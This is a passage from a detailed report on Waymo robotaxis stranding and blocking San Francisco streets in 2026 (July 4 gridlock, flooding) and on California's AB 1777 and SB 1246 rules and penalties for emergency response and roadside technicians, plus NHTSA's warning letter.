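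Lurie's letter probably blames the cars too much. Uber told the supervisors that at 9 PM, 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were going 10 miles an hour or slower, which it called twice as bad as on a busy Saturday the previous October. Uber competes with Waymo and was writing to blame Waymo's cars, but the figure shows only that traffic was slow. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the board of supervisors, wants state regulators to consider banning Waymos from the streets during major events, but even he described the stalled cars as one part of a "stew of bad things", according to Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*.

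### How many cars, and for how long

Reports from July give no total for the stuck cars, which Waymo described as "several" vehicles. A witness in the Presidio, Jermaine Ellis, saw about 20, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A long line of them blocked Edie Road, which leads to a roundabout in the park. KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026) reported that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. These counts may include some of the same cars.

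Even an exact count would not show how often Waymos fail on an ordinary day, without a closed bridge and 100,000 people leaving at once. To measure that, the city would need the number of stops per mile over many normal days, but Waymo files its stoppage reports with the CPUC confidentially.

It is also unclear how long the Waymos blocked the streets. One driver sat in Presidio traffic for two hours, and others near the Marina were still trapped after 1:30 AM, but those times measure the whole jam. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that people saw Waymos sit still for as long as 20 minutes, while witnesses cited by NBC Palm Springs (2026) described several that sat motionless for hours. Both can be true of different cars, since a working Waymo might wait 20 minutes in a slow line, but one with a dead battery would stay put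 until a truck came.

### Who moved them

Waymo confirmed that some cars ran out of battery and needed tows, but did not say how many. KQED later reported that there were "several" in *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026).

Waymo said its roadside team "worked quickly" with local authorities to clear the cars. Its spokesperson Chris Bonelli said the company had also worked closely with the city's Emergency Operations Center, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*. But Underscore SF (2026), a local news site, reported that parking officials organized the towing of Waymos that idled for too long, so Waymo's crews apparently did not clear all the cars themselves. The site did not name the officials' agency, and they may not have been city employees, because the Presidio is federal land with its own police.

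None of these accounts says who paid for the tows. The owner of a towed car usually has to pay to get it back, so Waymo probably paid the tow operators' charges even when officials ordered the tow. Those charges would not have covered the officials' time.

There is less evidence of harm to emergency services than after the blackout. Police confirmed that at least one driverless car was blocking traffic, but no account identifies an ambulance or fire engine that a Waymo delayed. Trock wrote that Waymo employees and local authorities, "particularly the fire department", took several hours to clear the cars. His account is weak evidence that firefighters moved cars in the Presidio. Trock also wrote that a Waymo carrying a passenger named Rose Peterson caught fire after driving over a firework, but ABC7 San Francisco reported that her car did not burn.

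An empty Waymo did burn that night, on Connecticut Street, across the city from the Presidio. Bonelli said the fire department and other city authorities removed it. Trock may have combined the two events. Firefighters go to any burning car, so this fire doesn't support the complaint about roadside assistance.

Lurie's letter has better evidence that responders tried to move stuck cars. He wrote that "reports indicated that public safety manual overrides did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). By "manual overrides" he presumably meant manual takeover. If the reports were right, someone tried it and failed, but Lurie did not say who tried or what went wrong.

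Two explanations fit what else happened that night. The car's battery may have been dead, or the officer may have been unable to reach Waymo, whose staff must authorize each takeover, because many people in the area lost cell phone service. The second explanation is more worrying because it would leave even a working car stuck, and big crowds often overload phone networks. Waymo could let responders take over a car without a phone connection, but it would need another way to keep strangers from driving off in one.

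### Why a dead battery is different

A Waymo that still works can move with remote advice or with an officer in the driver's seat. Neither helps when the main battery is empty, because the motors have no power. A few strong people might push the car to the curb, but it weighs more than two tons, and they could not take it out of park if the 12-volt battery had died too.

The speed of the cleanup depends on the number of tow trucks. Suppose 12 cars have dead batteries and three flatbeds are available, each needing 45 minutes to reach a car, load it and leave it out of the way. Clearing all 12 would take three hours. If the cars only needed advice, one remote worker spending 30 seconds on each could answer them all in six minutes. These numbers are illustrative, and the real wait may have been longer because the trucks had to drive through the same jam.

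A Waymo without power can also block working ones behind it. On a narrow road, they may have no way around it, however good the advice they get.

Waymo blamed the dead batteries on extreme congestion. That is probably only part of the explanation, because an electric car uses little energy while standing still. If a Waymo's computers, sensors and air conditioning together draw 3 kilowatts, which is a guess, a three-hour jam would use 9 kilowatt-hours, or a tenth of the Jaguar's battery capacity of about 90 kilowatt-hours. If that guess is right, the cars whose batteries died were already low on charge when they got stuck. Waymo could cheaply prevent most such cases by charging its cars before a big event and keeping any with a low battery away from the crowd.

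### Which of the blackout fixes applied

The software changes Waymo made after the blackout did little to help on July 4, because dark traffic signals were not the problem. Some of Waymo's other changes could have helped.

| Change after the blackout | Possible use on July 4 |
| --- | --- |
| Outage data that lets cars cross dark signals with fewer checks | None, because there was no blackout |
| Alert for a surge in requests about dark signals | None, for the same reason |
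| System for ranking problems, and more staff for large incidents | Could help cars waiting for advice, but not cars with dead batteries |
| Better training for emergency line staff | Could help callers who had phone service |
| Training for first responders | Could help with working cars, if manual takeover itself worked |

Communication with the city seems to have gone better than in December. Waymo said it was in close contact with the Emergency Operations Center, and nobody has reported a dispatcher waiting on hold for 53 minutes, as one did in December.

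It is less clear whether Waymo had enough remote workers. Philip Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that the company has only "a few dozen", which is too few if 100 cars get stuck at once. He also pointed out that a car with no connection can't send a request for help. Waymo has not said how many requests its staff received that night or how many cars lost their connection, so outsiders can't tell how much each problem contributed to the gridlock.

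None of the announced fixes gave Waymo more tow trucks or kept cars with low batteries out of the area. The law professors Bryant Walker Smith and Matt Wansley had called for broader plans that allow for lost communications and for overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, as Smith recalled in an article for Stanford CIS, a law school research center. A plan like that would have been more useful on July 4 than one written for another blackout, because Waymo needed trucks and perhaps a working phone network that day, whereas in December it had run short of people to answer requests.

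Waymo also had much more warning in July. It told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed to the congestion. Underscore SF objected that the city had announced the show on June 15 and the expected closures within days. Both may be right, since police may close extra streets as a crowd grows. But more than two weeks was long enough to decide how many cars to let into the Presidio and to station tow trucks at its edge.

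Afterward, Waymo promised less than it had in December. It said it would "apply any learnings to our operations" to cope better with major disruptions, but named no specific change. It also pointed to other big events its cars had handled well, including the NBA All-Star Weekend, the Super Bowl and World Cup games. This is some evidence that crowds alone don't strand its cars. But the Super Bowl and World Cup games were in Santa Clara, about 40 miles south of San Francisco, so they were a weak test of how the cars would handle a crowd at the Golden Gate Bridge.

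Lurie asked the state to make companies show, before they launch or expand a service, that they can quickly remove disabled cars from traffic lanes, using tests and exercises (Alvarez, 2026, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie calls for tougher robotaxi rules*). On July 28, he also backed a federal bill on robotaxis and emergencies (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). An exercise would be a good test of the tow trucks if it included many disabled cars and heavy traffic, since a company could otherwise pass with a few cars on a quiet street.

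Mandelman's idea of a ban during major events would be simpler to enforce. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that such restrictions might work for a short time in some situations, but that people such as hospital workers still need to travel on those days. A narrower ban would avoid most of that problem. For example, keeping Waymos out of just the Presidio on July 4 would have let them serve the rest of the city.

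### Flooded streets in November

On November 18, 2026, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco with up to three feet of water. On Oak Street, beside a long, narrow park called the Panhandle, water spouted from manholes and covered two lanes. A Waymo stopped in front of the spouting water and blocked one of the few lanes still usable. Other drivers steered into deeper water to get past it, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026), which quotes SFist and the San Francisco Chronicle. These accounts don't report who removed the car or how long that took.

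More is known about a Waymo that stopped on Fell Street at Masonic Avenue. Its passenger, Amy Gutierrez, called the company, and support staff transferred her to three specialists in turn. They took half an hour, with false starts, to get the car into the right lane. Remote assistance eventually worked, and nobody had to come to the scene. Gutierrez described staff maneuvering the car from a distance, but Waymo says its staff never drive cars remotely, so they were probably proposing paths until the software accepted one.

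Caution may have been reasonable. Earlier in 2026, a fault had caused Waymos in San Antonio to drive into deeply flooded streets, as Barmann noted, and a car that stops short of the water is much safer for its passengers. The car on Oak Street caused trouble because of where it stopped. A careful human driver might also have refused to go on, but would probably have tried to pull over or back up first.

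The Fell Street case also shows how quickly many stuck cars at once could tie up Waymo's staff. If a routine request takes 30 seconds, a half-hour case takes as much work as 60 routine requests. A few dozen such cases at the same time would occupy a large share of the remote workers, who numbered about 70 in February.

Waymo suspended service for the rest of the day, but only after cars had gotten stuck in the streets. It had also acted late in the blackout, pausing rides almost an hour after the backlog began. Stopping new trips earlier would have left some people without a ride in a storm, but fewer cars would have needed rescue from the flooded streets.

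## California's rules on who must answer and who must come

On July 1, 2026, three days before the fireworks gridlock, California began requiring robotaxi companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. The requirement comes from AB 1777, which Assemblymember Phil Ting wrote after San Francisco's public safety officials complained about driverless cars. The bill became law on September 27, 2024, according to LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), but its main provisions took effect almost two years later. The DMV finalized the detailed rules implementing it on April 28, 2026.

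AB 1777 does not require anyone to come to the car. A second law, SB 1246, will require this from July 1, 2028. In the two years between, Waymo must answer the phone but can choose whether to send a roadside crew.

### Thirty seconds to pick up

AB 1777 covers cars with no human operator inside. The company must staff its emergency line, which is free to public agencies, whenever one of its cars is on a public road, and a person must answer within 30 seconds. That person must know what the company's cars are doing and be able to stop a car, let the caller move it, or make it move as the caller directs. Each car must also have a two-way voice device that connects someone standing nearby to one of these workers within 30 seconds. GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 1246* (2026) reprints these provisions and the full text of the later law.

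Neither a recorded greeting nor a receptionist who knows nothing about the cars would satisfy the rule. But the deadline applies only to answering the call, so a worker who answers in 20 seconds and then takes 40 minutes to get the car out of the road has met it.

The voice device gives San Francisco's fire department something it asked for in 2023. The city also wanted a light on the outside of the car to show first responders whether the automated system was on and whether the car would stay stopped. The DMV accepted the industry's arguments and removed that requirement from its draft. SFMTA complained, but the final rules require only an indicator inside the cabin. A firefighter walking up to a Waymo still has to look inside or talk to someone to find out whether it might drive off.

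### Two minutes to redirect the fleet

Under AB 1777, an official can send a company an emergency geofencing message that identifies an area by as little as a street address. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The California DMV warned in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that it may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars violate the zone.

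One council member said Austin's zone took half an hour on the night of the shooting, far longer than California's two-minute deadline. That deadline applies only to giving the order. The law sets no deadline for the cars to leave, and a Waymo already stuck inside the zone can't follow the order.

AB 1777 did not require the company to confirm that it had received a message. SB 1246 adds that duty from July 2028, again with a two-minute limit. These confirmations would help settle disputes like the one in Austin over how soon Waymo had acted.

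### The law expects responders to drive

AB 1777 also supports the practice that Alan Wong criticized. If a car has a system that lets someone at the scene take control, the company must give police and firefighters access to it in an emergency so they can immobilize or move the car. The company must also train them to use it and review the training regularly. In March, Waymo's Sam Cooper answered the supervisors' complaints by describing the company's training program. State law would make such training compulsory four months later.

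The legislature had good reason to require this, since first responders had asked for it. The law also limits the duty to emergencies, so it doesn't make manual takeover the normal way to clear a street. But if an officer's call to Waymo doesn't get the car moving, the officer can only drive it away or wait for a crew that the company has no legal duty to send.

Paramedics are in a weaker position than police and firefighters. They can call the emergency line and ask the remote worker to let them move the car. But the law does not require companies to train them, even though an ambulance crew may be the first to need the road.

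### Notices without fines

Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the procedure. The officer records the alleged violation, the time, the place and the license plate, and confirms that the automated system was on. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it urgent because the car drove dangerously.

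The notice carries no fine. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a June hearing, found it unclear what, if anything, the DMV would do with a notice. It also warned that police need not send the DMV a copy, which would leave the department relying on companies to report their own violations. That is true of traffic stops, but in other circumstances the rule requires the officer to send copies to both the DMV and the company. An officer would probably have to send both copies for a Waymo stuck across an intersection, because the officer has not pulled it over.

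The DMV's powers changed more. Under the 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and it had taken action against just two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. It can now also cut a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or require a person in the car, and it can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard".

Companies must also report every "immobilization" quarterly, beginning with the first full quarter after the rules took effect. The DMV defines this as a stop in an active traffic lane that requires someone to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. The reports must state how many minutes the stop lasted, what the company tried first, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle.

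The DMV's measure is much narrower than the CPUC's stoppage event. It would have included at most 63 of the 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco blackout, so it comes closer to the number of cars that somebody had to move off the road. But it would leave out a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for 20 minutes and then drove on by itself. San Francisco needs both measures to plan for emergencies.

### Compliance since July

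There is little public evidence of how well companies have complied. Neither Waymo nor the DMV appears to have published how quickly Waymo answers its emergency line, how fast it acts on geofencing messages, or how many notices of noncompliance it has received. Companies must certify that they comply fully before the DMV renews a permit or approves a larger territory, but these certifications are self-reported.

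The first test came on July 4, three days after responders gained a legal right to access manual takeover. Takeovers reportedly failed that night. Waymo may have broken the law if they failed because nobody could reach its staff, but it probably did not if the cars' batteries were dead.

The clearest sign of enforcement is the DMV's November freeway ban. According to Paoletto, one cause was an incident in which three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another was a Waymo that tried to pass highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, when police slow or hold back the cars behind them. Waymo must show that its cars can handle emergency scenes and construction zones before they return to freeways. The DMV has evidently begun to use its new powers, but the ban was about how the cars drove, so it doesn't show whether Waymo answers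 the phone in time.

### Someone must come

Dave Cortese, a Democratic state senator from San Jose, wrote SB 1246, and SEIU California, the state branch of the service workers' union, sponsored it. The Assembly passed it 65–11 on August 30, 2026, the Senate agreed to the final text 28–7 the next day, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 30.

From July 2028, a company must immediately dispatch a local incident technician when an emergency official or a 911 center asks, or when it learns, "electronically or otherwise", that a car has crashed, become immobilized, blocked traffic or needs someone on the spot to remove it. A car normally alerts Waymo when it gets stuck, so the company would have to send a technician without waiting for a police officer to call.

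The technician must have the authority to coordinate with officials at the scene and be able to drive or tow the car away. Traffic and parking enforcement staff can also request a technician, so a city's parking officers would not have to arrange the towing themselves, as parking officials did on July 4.

Waymo already has roadside crews, and the law lets it use either employees or contractors. A contractor must employ at least 50 technicians or work through a tow operator that has an arrangement with the police or a transportation agency. An earlier draft had only the 50-person rule, which the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) called "seemingly arbitrary". The committee's analyst pointed out that a small tow company nearby might clear the street faster than a large contractor 30 minutes away. Allowing tow operators answers much of that objection.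 Using DoorDash couriers, an idea that came up at the San Francisco hearing, would probably not meet these requirements, because most couriers are not employees.

### When many cars fail at once

If a fleetwide failure may create a traffic hazard or impede an emergency response, the company must immediately tell the affected cities where its cars are and what condition they are in. During the blackout, the city pieced this information together from phone calls and the mayor's text messages. The company must also send technicians, "where appropriate", to cars that its remote staff cannot recover.

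The same committee had worried that an earlier definition of a fleetwide failure would send dispatchers too many notices, since it covered any event affecting "multiple" cars. The final version covers only events that affect a "substantial number" of cars in one city or county and arise from something the cars share, such as software, communications or an operational system. The blackout probably qualifies, because the cars all depended on the same overloaded remote staff. July 4 is harder to classify, because closed roads, crowds and low batteries are not obviously failures of a shared system, although the loss of phone service might be. Waymo could have argued that it owed the city no notice that night.

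SB 1246 also tightens the rules for remote staff by requiring a company to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions it plans for, and enough workers to respond immediately to every request. The company is excused if the cellular network fails for reasons outside the company's control. Taken literally, the staffing requirement would forbid a queue of requests like the one during the blackout.

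### Response times and public data

The law sets no deadline for a technician to arrive. By July 1, 2028, the DMV must adopt guidelines on reasonable response times that account for the location, the traffic, the seriousness of the incident and the size of the company's local fleet. It must also consider whether the company can handle several incidents at once, which was the main difficulty in the blackout. SB 1246 sets no penalty for missing the guidelines.

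Companies will have to keep and submit to the DMV every quarter records of how long their technicians take to respond. The department will publish summary statistics for each company. San Francisco's supervisors had asked for quarterly publication when they endorsed the bill in July, and they got most of what they wanted, though not the underlying records. The figures should show whether Waymo's crews arrive "within a few minutes", as the company promises its riders.

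### What the legislature removed

Cortese's bill was much stricter when it reached its first committees. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes the March 24 version, which differs from the law in most important details.

| Subject | March 2026 version | Law as signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technician's arrival | Within 10 minutes of a crash or a request | Immediate dispatch, with DMV guidelines on arrival |
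| Remote staff | At least one worker for every three passenger cars | No ratio, but enough staff to respond immediately |
| Location and license | Remote workers and technicians in the US with California licenses | Remote drivers only, in the US with a license valid in California |
| Clearing a blocked lane | 5 minutes if the car could drive, 30 if it needed a crew or a tow | No general deadline |
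| Blocking an emergency | $10,000 per car, with no minimum time | Up to $10,000 per car, after 30 minutes from a request |
| Repeated violations | Three were grounds for action against the company's permit | No such rule |
| Cars without manual controls | Had to have an emergency steering wheel | Remote staff must be able to stop the car, move it or put it in neutral |

The arrival rule weakened in stages. In May, Cortese replaced the 10-minute requirement with immediate dispatch and arrival within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). When the bill reached the Assembly, it instead required the DMV to set maximum times by regulation. The Assembly Committee on Transportation turned those maximums into guidelines, and its *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) argued that a fixed limit "sets an AV company up for failure" because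 traffic is unpredictable.

The staffing ratio went from one worker for every three cars to one for every five, and then was dropped. Either ratio would have forced Waymo, which has about 70 remote workers on duty, to hire many more. The 829 Waymos in the blackout area alone would have needed 277 workers under the first ratio and 166 under the second. If each of those 166 workers cleared a request every 30 seconds, they could have handled 332 a minute, about twice the 160 in the earlier backlog example. Most of them would have had little to do on an ordinary day.

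The committee relied partly on a study by Bogg and Birrell, which found that people supervise automated vehicles best when they have five to seven each. With only three, they tended to micromanage and to mistake normal driving for a problem. This is only weak evidence against the original ratio, because the people in the study watched their vehicles continuously. Waymo's workers respond to help requests from cars, so the right number of cars per worker depends on how many requests arrive at once. The performance standard in the final law suits that work better than a fixed ratio, if somebody enforces it.

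Waymo can probably keep its remote assistance workers in the Philippines, because the location rule in the final law now covers only remote drivers. The DMV's rules require remote assistants to have a driver's license, but the department told the committee that a foreign license is enough. In the opening findings of SB 1246, the legislature still declares that people who give cars "remote input" must be in the United States, but no operative section requires this.

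The early version would have required the highway patrol to approve every company's manual takeover system. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' staff expected this to cost the patrol millions of dollars a year and could not say whether fees would cover it. The final law drops that requirement and instead has the state's commission on police training standards approve training.

### The case against the bill

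The industry mainly asked for more time. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association told the Assembly Committee on Transportation that the bill conflicted with rules due to take effect within weeks, and that legislators should first see how those rules worked. Tesla, Zoox and dozens of other companies and business groups also registered opposition. Waymo, which had the most at stake, was not on the committees' lists.

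Waiting made sense for the staffing ratio, because a fixed number of workers would only add expense if companies could meet the 30-second rule with fewer. It made less sense for the technician requirement, because AB 1777 did not make companies send anyone, so experience with its phone rule would not show whether they came when police needed them. The opponents did get their delay in practice, since AB 1777's rules will have been in force for two years when SB 1246 begins.

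They also called the 10-minute rule impossible to meet. In their letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, they said that the average commute in Los Angeles takes nearly 32 minutes and that parts of Interstate 40 have more than 60 miles between exits. The second claim looks wrong. Their example was the stretch between exits 50 and 78, which should be about 28 miles apart because California numbers its exits by the mile. Still, nobody could drive 28 miles in 10 minutes, and it was a poor rule to set the same deadline for a desert highway and a city center.

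The comparison with commuting is less convincing, because a company chooses where to station its technicians and can spread them around a city as fire departments do with their stations. Waymo's promise to riders would be reckless if a crew usually needed half an hour. The opponents had a stronger point about disasters, because a technician has to drive through the same traffic jam as everyone else.

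The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected to the bill in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), a comment sent to Cortese in April. It argued that the bill would reset two years of work on AB 1777, and it criticized "rigid, prescriptive rules" that departed from performance-based standards. That description fits the steering wheel and staffing ratio requirements, which told companies how to run their service. It fits the deadlines for clearing a lane less well, because requiring a car to be out of the way within 30 minutes sets a performance standard and leaves the method to the company. The legislature dropped both kinds of rule.

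The industry's last major objection was that letting cities enforce the law would create a patchwork across the state. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance noted that city attorneys can already bring cases against passenger carriers that break the law. Robotaxi services are legally passenger carriers, so for them, at least, local enforcement was less new than the opponents suggested.

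### The supporters' replies

Senator Dave Cortese answered the general worry about innovation by saying that California could keep its lead "while also protecting the safety of our communities", according to his office. He had argued earlier, in his office's *No Driver, No Oversight?*, that deployment was moving faster than oversight and that Californians should not be "test subjects for unfinished technology".

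Senator Dave Cortese's argument for technicians was more specific. In *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, a statement from his office, he said that responders need a line to someone who can act, "not a corporate voicemail". AB 1777 had already addressed the voicemail problem, at least in law. His stronger argument was that companies should not "leave first responders to figure out the consequences" when a car blocks the road. The statement also repeats the mistaken figure of about 1,500 stalled vehicles in the blackout.

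SEIU California responded to the argument for waiting by saying the blackout had shown that the existing rules were inadequate for so many cars. The union wrote that the bill would "ease the burden on local government resources". It also told the Assembly Committee on Transportation that robotaxis replace American drivers, so the new remote jobs should be in the United States. The legislature mostly rejected this employment argument, which has little bearing on how quickly a stuck car moves.

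The California Professional Firefighters, whose argument was closest to Wong's, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that firefighters who have to "divert from their critical, life-saving work" to move a driverless car put themselves and the public at risk. The California Association of Highway Patrolmen also supported the bill, as did the California Police Chiefs Association by the time the bill reached Newsom. So the groups whose members drive the cars away wanted companies to send someone else, but they also wanted to keep the power to move the cars themselves.

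### How the penalties work

SB 1246 has two penalties. For either one, a city attorney or county counsel must sue, and a court decides whether to impose the penalty and how large it should be. An officer cannot write a fine at the scene, although SEIU 1021's *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer* described the bill as letting local governments impose fines.

The first penalty is up to $5,000 for each violation of the section on technicians, such as failing to dispatch one immediately or to tell a city about a fleetwide failure. The second is up to $10,000 for each commercial car that obstructs or interferes with an emergency or a police operation for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes start when an official requests a technician, even if the car was already in the way.

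The court must consider how serious the violation was, whether it was repeated, and whether it interfered with an emergency response. It may also consider circumstances beyond the company's control.

The law is not yet in force, so none of the incidents so far could lead to a penalty. Applying it to them hypothetically still gives an idea of how strong it is.

### The Redwood City fire

Cortese's office cited the Waymo stranded at the grass fire in August 2025 as a reason for the bill, but the law might have cost the company very little in that case. The highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to move the car, and the larger penalty applies only after more than 30 minutes. There is also no record that anyone requested a technician, so the 30-minute period may never have begun.

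The smaller penalty, of up to $5,000, is more plausible. Waymo knew that its car could not leave, and it called 911. Under SB 1246 it would also have had to send its own technician at once. A court could impose the penalty if Waymo arranged the tow truck only after the officer had parked the car. Waymo could reply that roadblocks and the fire would have kept a technician out, but the duty is to dispatch one, and a technician waiting at the roadblock could at least have taken over from the officer there.

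### The San Francisco blackout

At most 63 of the blackout's long stops ended with someone retrieving the car. If Waymo had failed to dispatch a technician immediately in all 63 cases, the maximum penalty would have been $315,000, or $5,000 for each. Failing to notify the city promptly could have added $5,000. The $315,000 equals about 79 cents for each of the 400,000 paid rides Waymo was giving every week by February.

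The actual sum would almost certainly have been lower. Waymo's crews and tow trucks collected nearly all of these cars, so the city would have had to prove that the company was slow to send them. If a court had penalized Waymo only for the cars that first responders moved, the maximum would have been $10,000 by Waymo's count of two, or $20,000 by the city's count of at least four.

A city attorney could seek far more, up to about $8 million, because the duty to dispatch applies whenever a car becomes immobilized or obstructs traffic. Read literally, that might include all 1,593 stops. A court would probably resist that reading, because most of the cars drove on before a technician could have reached them. In a fleetwide failure, the law also directs companies to send technicians to cars that remote staff can't recover, which suggests that the legislature did not expect a technician at every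 stop.

The larger penalty depends on whether the car is still obstructing the response 30 minutes after a technician is requested. City staff called Waymo at 5:28 PM about the car that had stopped an ambulance near Natoma and 7th Streets. If that call counted as a request for a technician, the 30 minutes ended at 5:58. Staff called again at 5:55 to ask when the crew would arrive, but the city's published account does not give the time when the car moved. Waymo would have owed up to $10,000 if the car was still obstructing the response after 5:58, and nothing under this provision if it was not. The March version of the bill had no such threshold, so each of the three emergency responses that a Waymo obstructed that day could have cost the company $10,000, including the one at the substation, where firefighters moved the car themselves.

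### Would a 53-minute hold cost anything?

A 53-minute wait on the emergency line would break the 30-second rule, but the city could not sue under SB 1246 over the wait itself. The rule is in AB 1777's section of the vehicle code, and SB 1246's penalties do not apply to it. The city would have to rely on the DMV, which can restrict the company's permit.

A long hold could even protect the company from the larger penalty. The 30 minutes begin when an official requests a technician, and a dispatcher on hold has not yet been able to make that request. On Grant Avenue, where a Waymo blocked a fire unit, a dispatcher called at 5:43 PM and was still waiting ten minutes later. If someone had answered at 5:54, the company would have had until 6:24 to clear the street. The city could argue that the call attempt or the mayor's 5:46 text counted as a request, but the law doesn't settle either point.

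The hold would not excuse Waymo from the smaller penalty. Its own systems alert it when a car is stuck, and that alert is enough to trigger its duty to send someone.

| Case | Dispatch penalty | Obstruction penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redwood City fire | Up to $5,000 if Waymo sent nobody at once | Probably none |
| Cars retrieved in the blackout | At most $315,000 for 63 cars | Only for cars that obstructed an emergency |
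| Ambulance near Natoma and 7th | Up to $5,000, included in the row above if someone retrieved the car | Up to $10,000 if the obstruction lasted past 5:58 PM |
| 53-minute hold | None for the hold itself | None, and it could delay the start of the 30 minutes |
| July 4 gridlock | Up to $5,000 for each stuck car that Waymo did not promptly send someone to | None known, since no account identifies a blocked emergency vehicle |

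### The responders' time

SB 1246 does not repay first responders for their work. Any penalty goes to the city or county that brings the case, and the amount does not depend on the hours its staff spent. In the Redwood City case, a penalty would have gone to the city or the county, but the officer who moved the car worked for the state.

If the company has already dispatched a technician, an officer who drives a Waymo away in two minutes would usually earn the city nothing. Moving the car would also stop time from counting toward the larger penalty. The company is therefore most likely to pay when responders leave its car where it is, which is riskiest in an emergency.

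The law passes one public cost on to companies by letting the state's police training commission charge them for reviewing and certifying the training they give first responders. Cities still pay their officers for the time they spend learning to move the cars. SB 1246 leaves cities free to use their other enforcement powers, so San Francisco could still pursue the cost recovery law that Connie Chan proposed.

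## Rules from Washington, Texas and the District of Columbia

In April 2026, WIRED reported that emergency officials from San Francisco and Austin had taken their complaints about Waymo to a private meeting with NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told the agency that her city was seeing "backsliding of some things that had been improved upon", according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, which drew on WIRED's article.

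### What the cities told NHTSA

The officials complained about "the human element", apparently meaning that the cars froze when they had to deal with people at an emergency scene. They also said reaching someone at Waymo had taken up to three minutes. That is much shorter than the 53-minute call during the San Francisco blackout, but six times the 30 seconds California has allowed since July.

Neither city has published figures showing whether the cars got worse. Carroll may have meant something that would not appear in a count of incidents, such as an old fault returning after Waymo had fixed it.

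Waymo told WIRED that since the ambulance incident it had contacted officials to set up clearer lines of communication. Jalopnik reported that the incident and the officials were both in San Francisco, but the shooting was in Austin, so Waymo may have meant officials there.

The Jalopnik writer, who has trained as a first responder, also read Waymo's training slides. The slides give a decent overview of the car, but their only advice for when it doesn't react to a responder is to call the company. Waymo's longer guide covers that situation.

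### NHTSA's warning

On July 8, four days after the fireworks gridlock in San Francisco, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to driverless car developers. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of the cars interfering with police and other first responders over several months. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

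Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for when a system works as designed but the design can't handle the situation. He also rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Both points imply that the cars' driving software is at fault. NHTSA can order a recall over a safety defect, so any company that received the letter had some reason to take its wording seriously.

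Morrison's demands were fairly mild. He told companies to start work on the problem immediately and promised to schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions, but he set no date for the fix. The headline of TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* incorrectly gave the end of July as the deadline for fixing the problem. Morrison wrote that NHTSA would continue to use its enforcement powers against developers that left significant safety concerns unaddressed, but he did not specify a penalty.

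The letter named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) concluded that Morrison meant Waymo, which declined to comment. As of July 15, NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation into the problem, though it often does so for similar concerns. It does not appear to have opened one since, or to have ordered a recall over interference with first responders. No company seems to have published what it told the agency. Waymo's June recall came before the letter and concerned construction zones. The toughest action since the letter has been California's November freeway ban.

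Better software would prevent some of the cases in which responders have to move a Waymo. TNW mentioned a June case in which an officer moved one that was blocking the way to a natural gas explosion at an apartment building, which brings the known takeovers to at least 12. But the cars that waited at dark signals in the blackout had not misread an emergency scene, and the cars with dead batteries on July 4 needed tow trucks. Axios expected companies either to improve their technology or to hire more remote staff to get cars out of the way. Morrison did not ask for more roadside crews.

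Federal rules may follow. NHTSA announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter, that it had begun work on national performance standards for driverless cars and was drafting its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. Either the standards or the guidance could cover emergency scenes.

The same press release promoted changes that could make stuck cars harder to move. NHTSA is updating equipment standards written for cars with human drivers, and the government has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for driverless cars. As TNW pointed out, the changes could help companies such as Tesla and Zoox build cars without steering wheels or pedals. The Austin police officer who drove a robotaxi into a garage could not have done so without those controls. Unless the maker provides another way to move such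 a car, responders would have to push it or wait for a tow truck.

### Mullin's bill: a phone line and a two-minute rule

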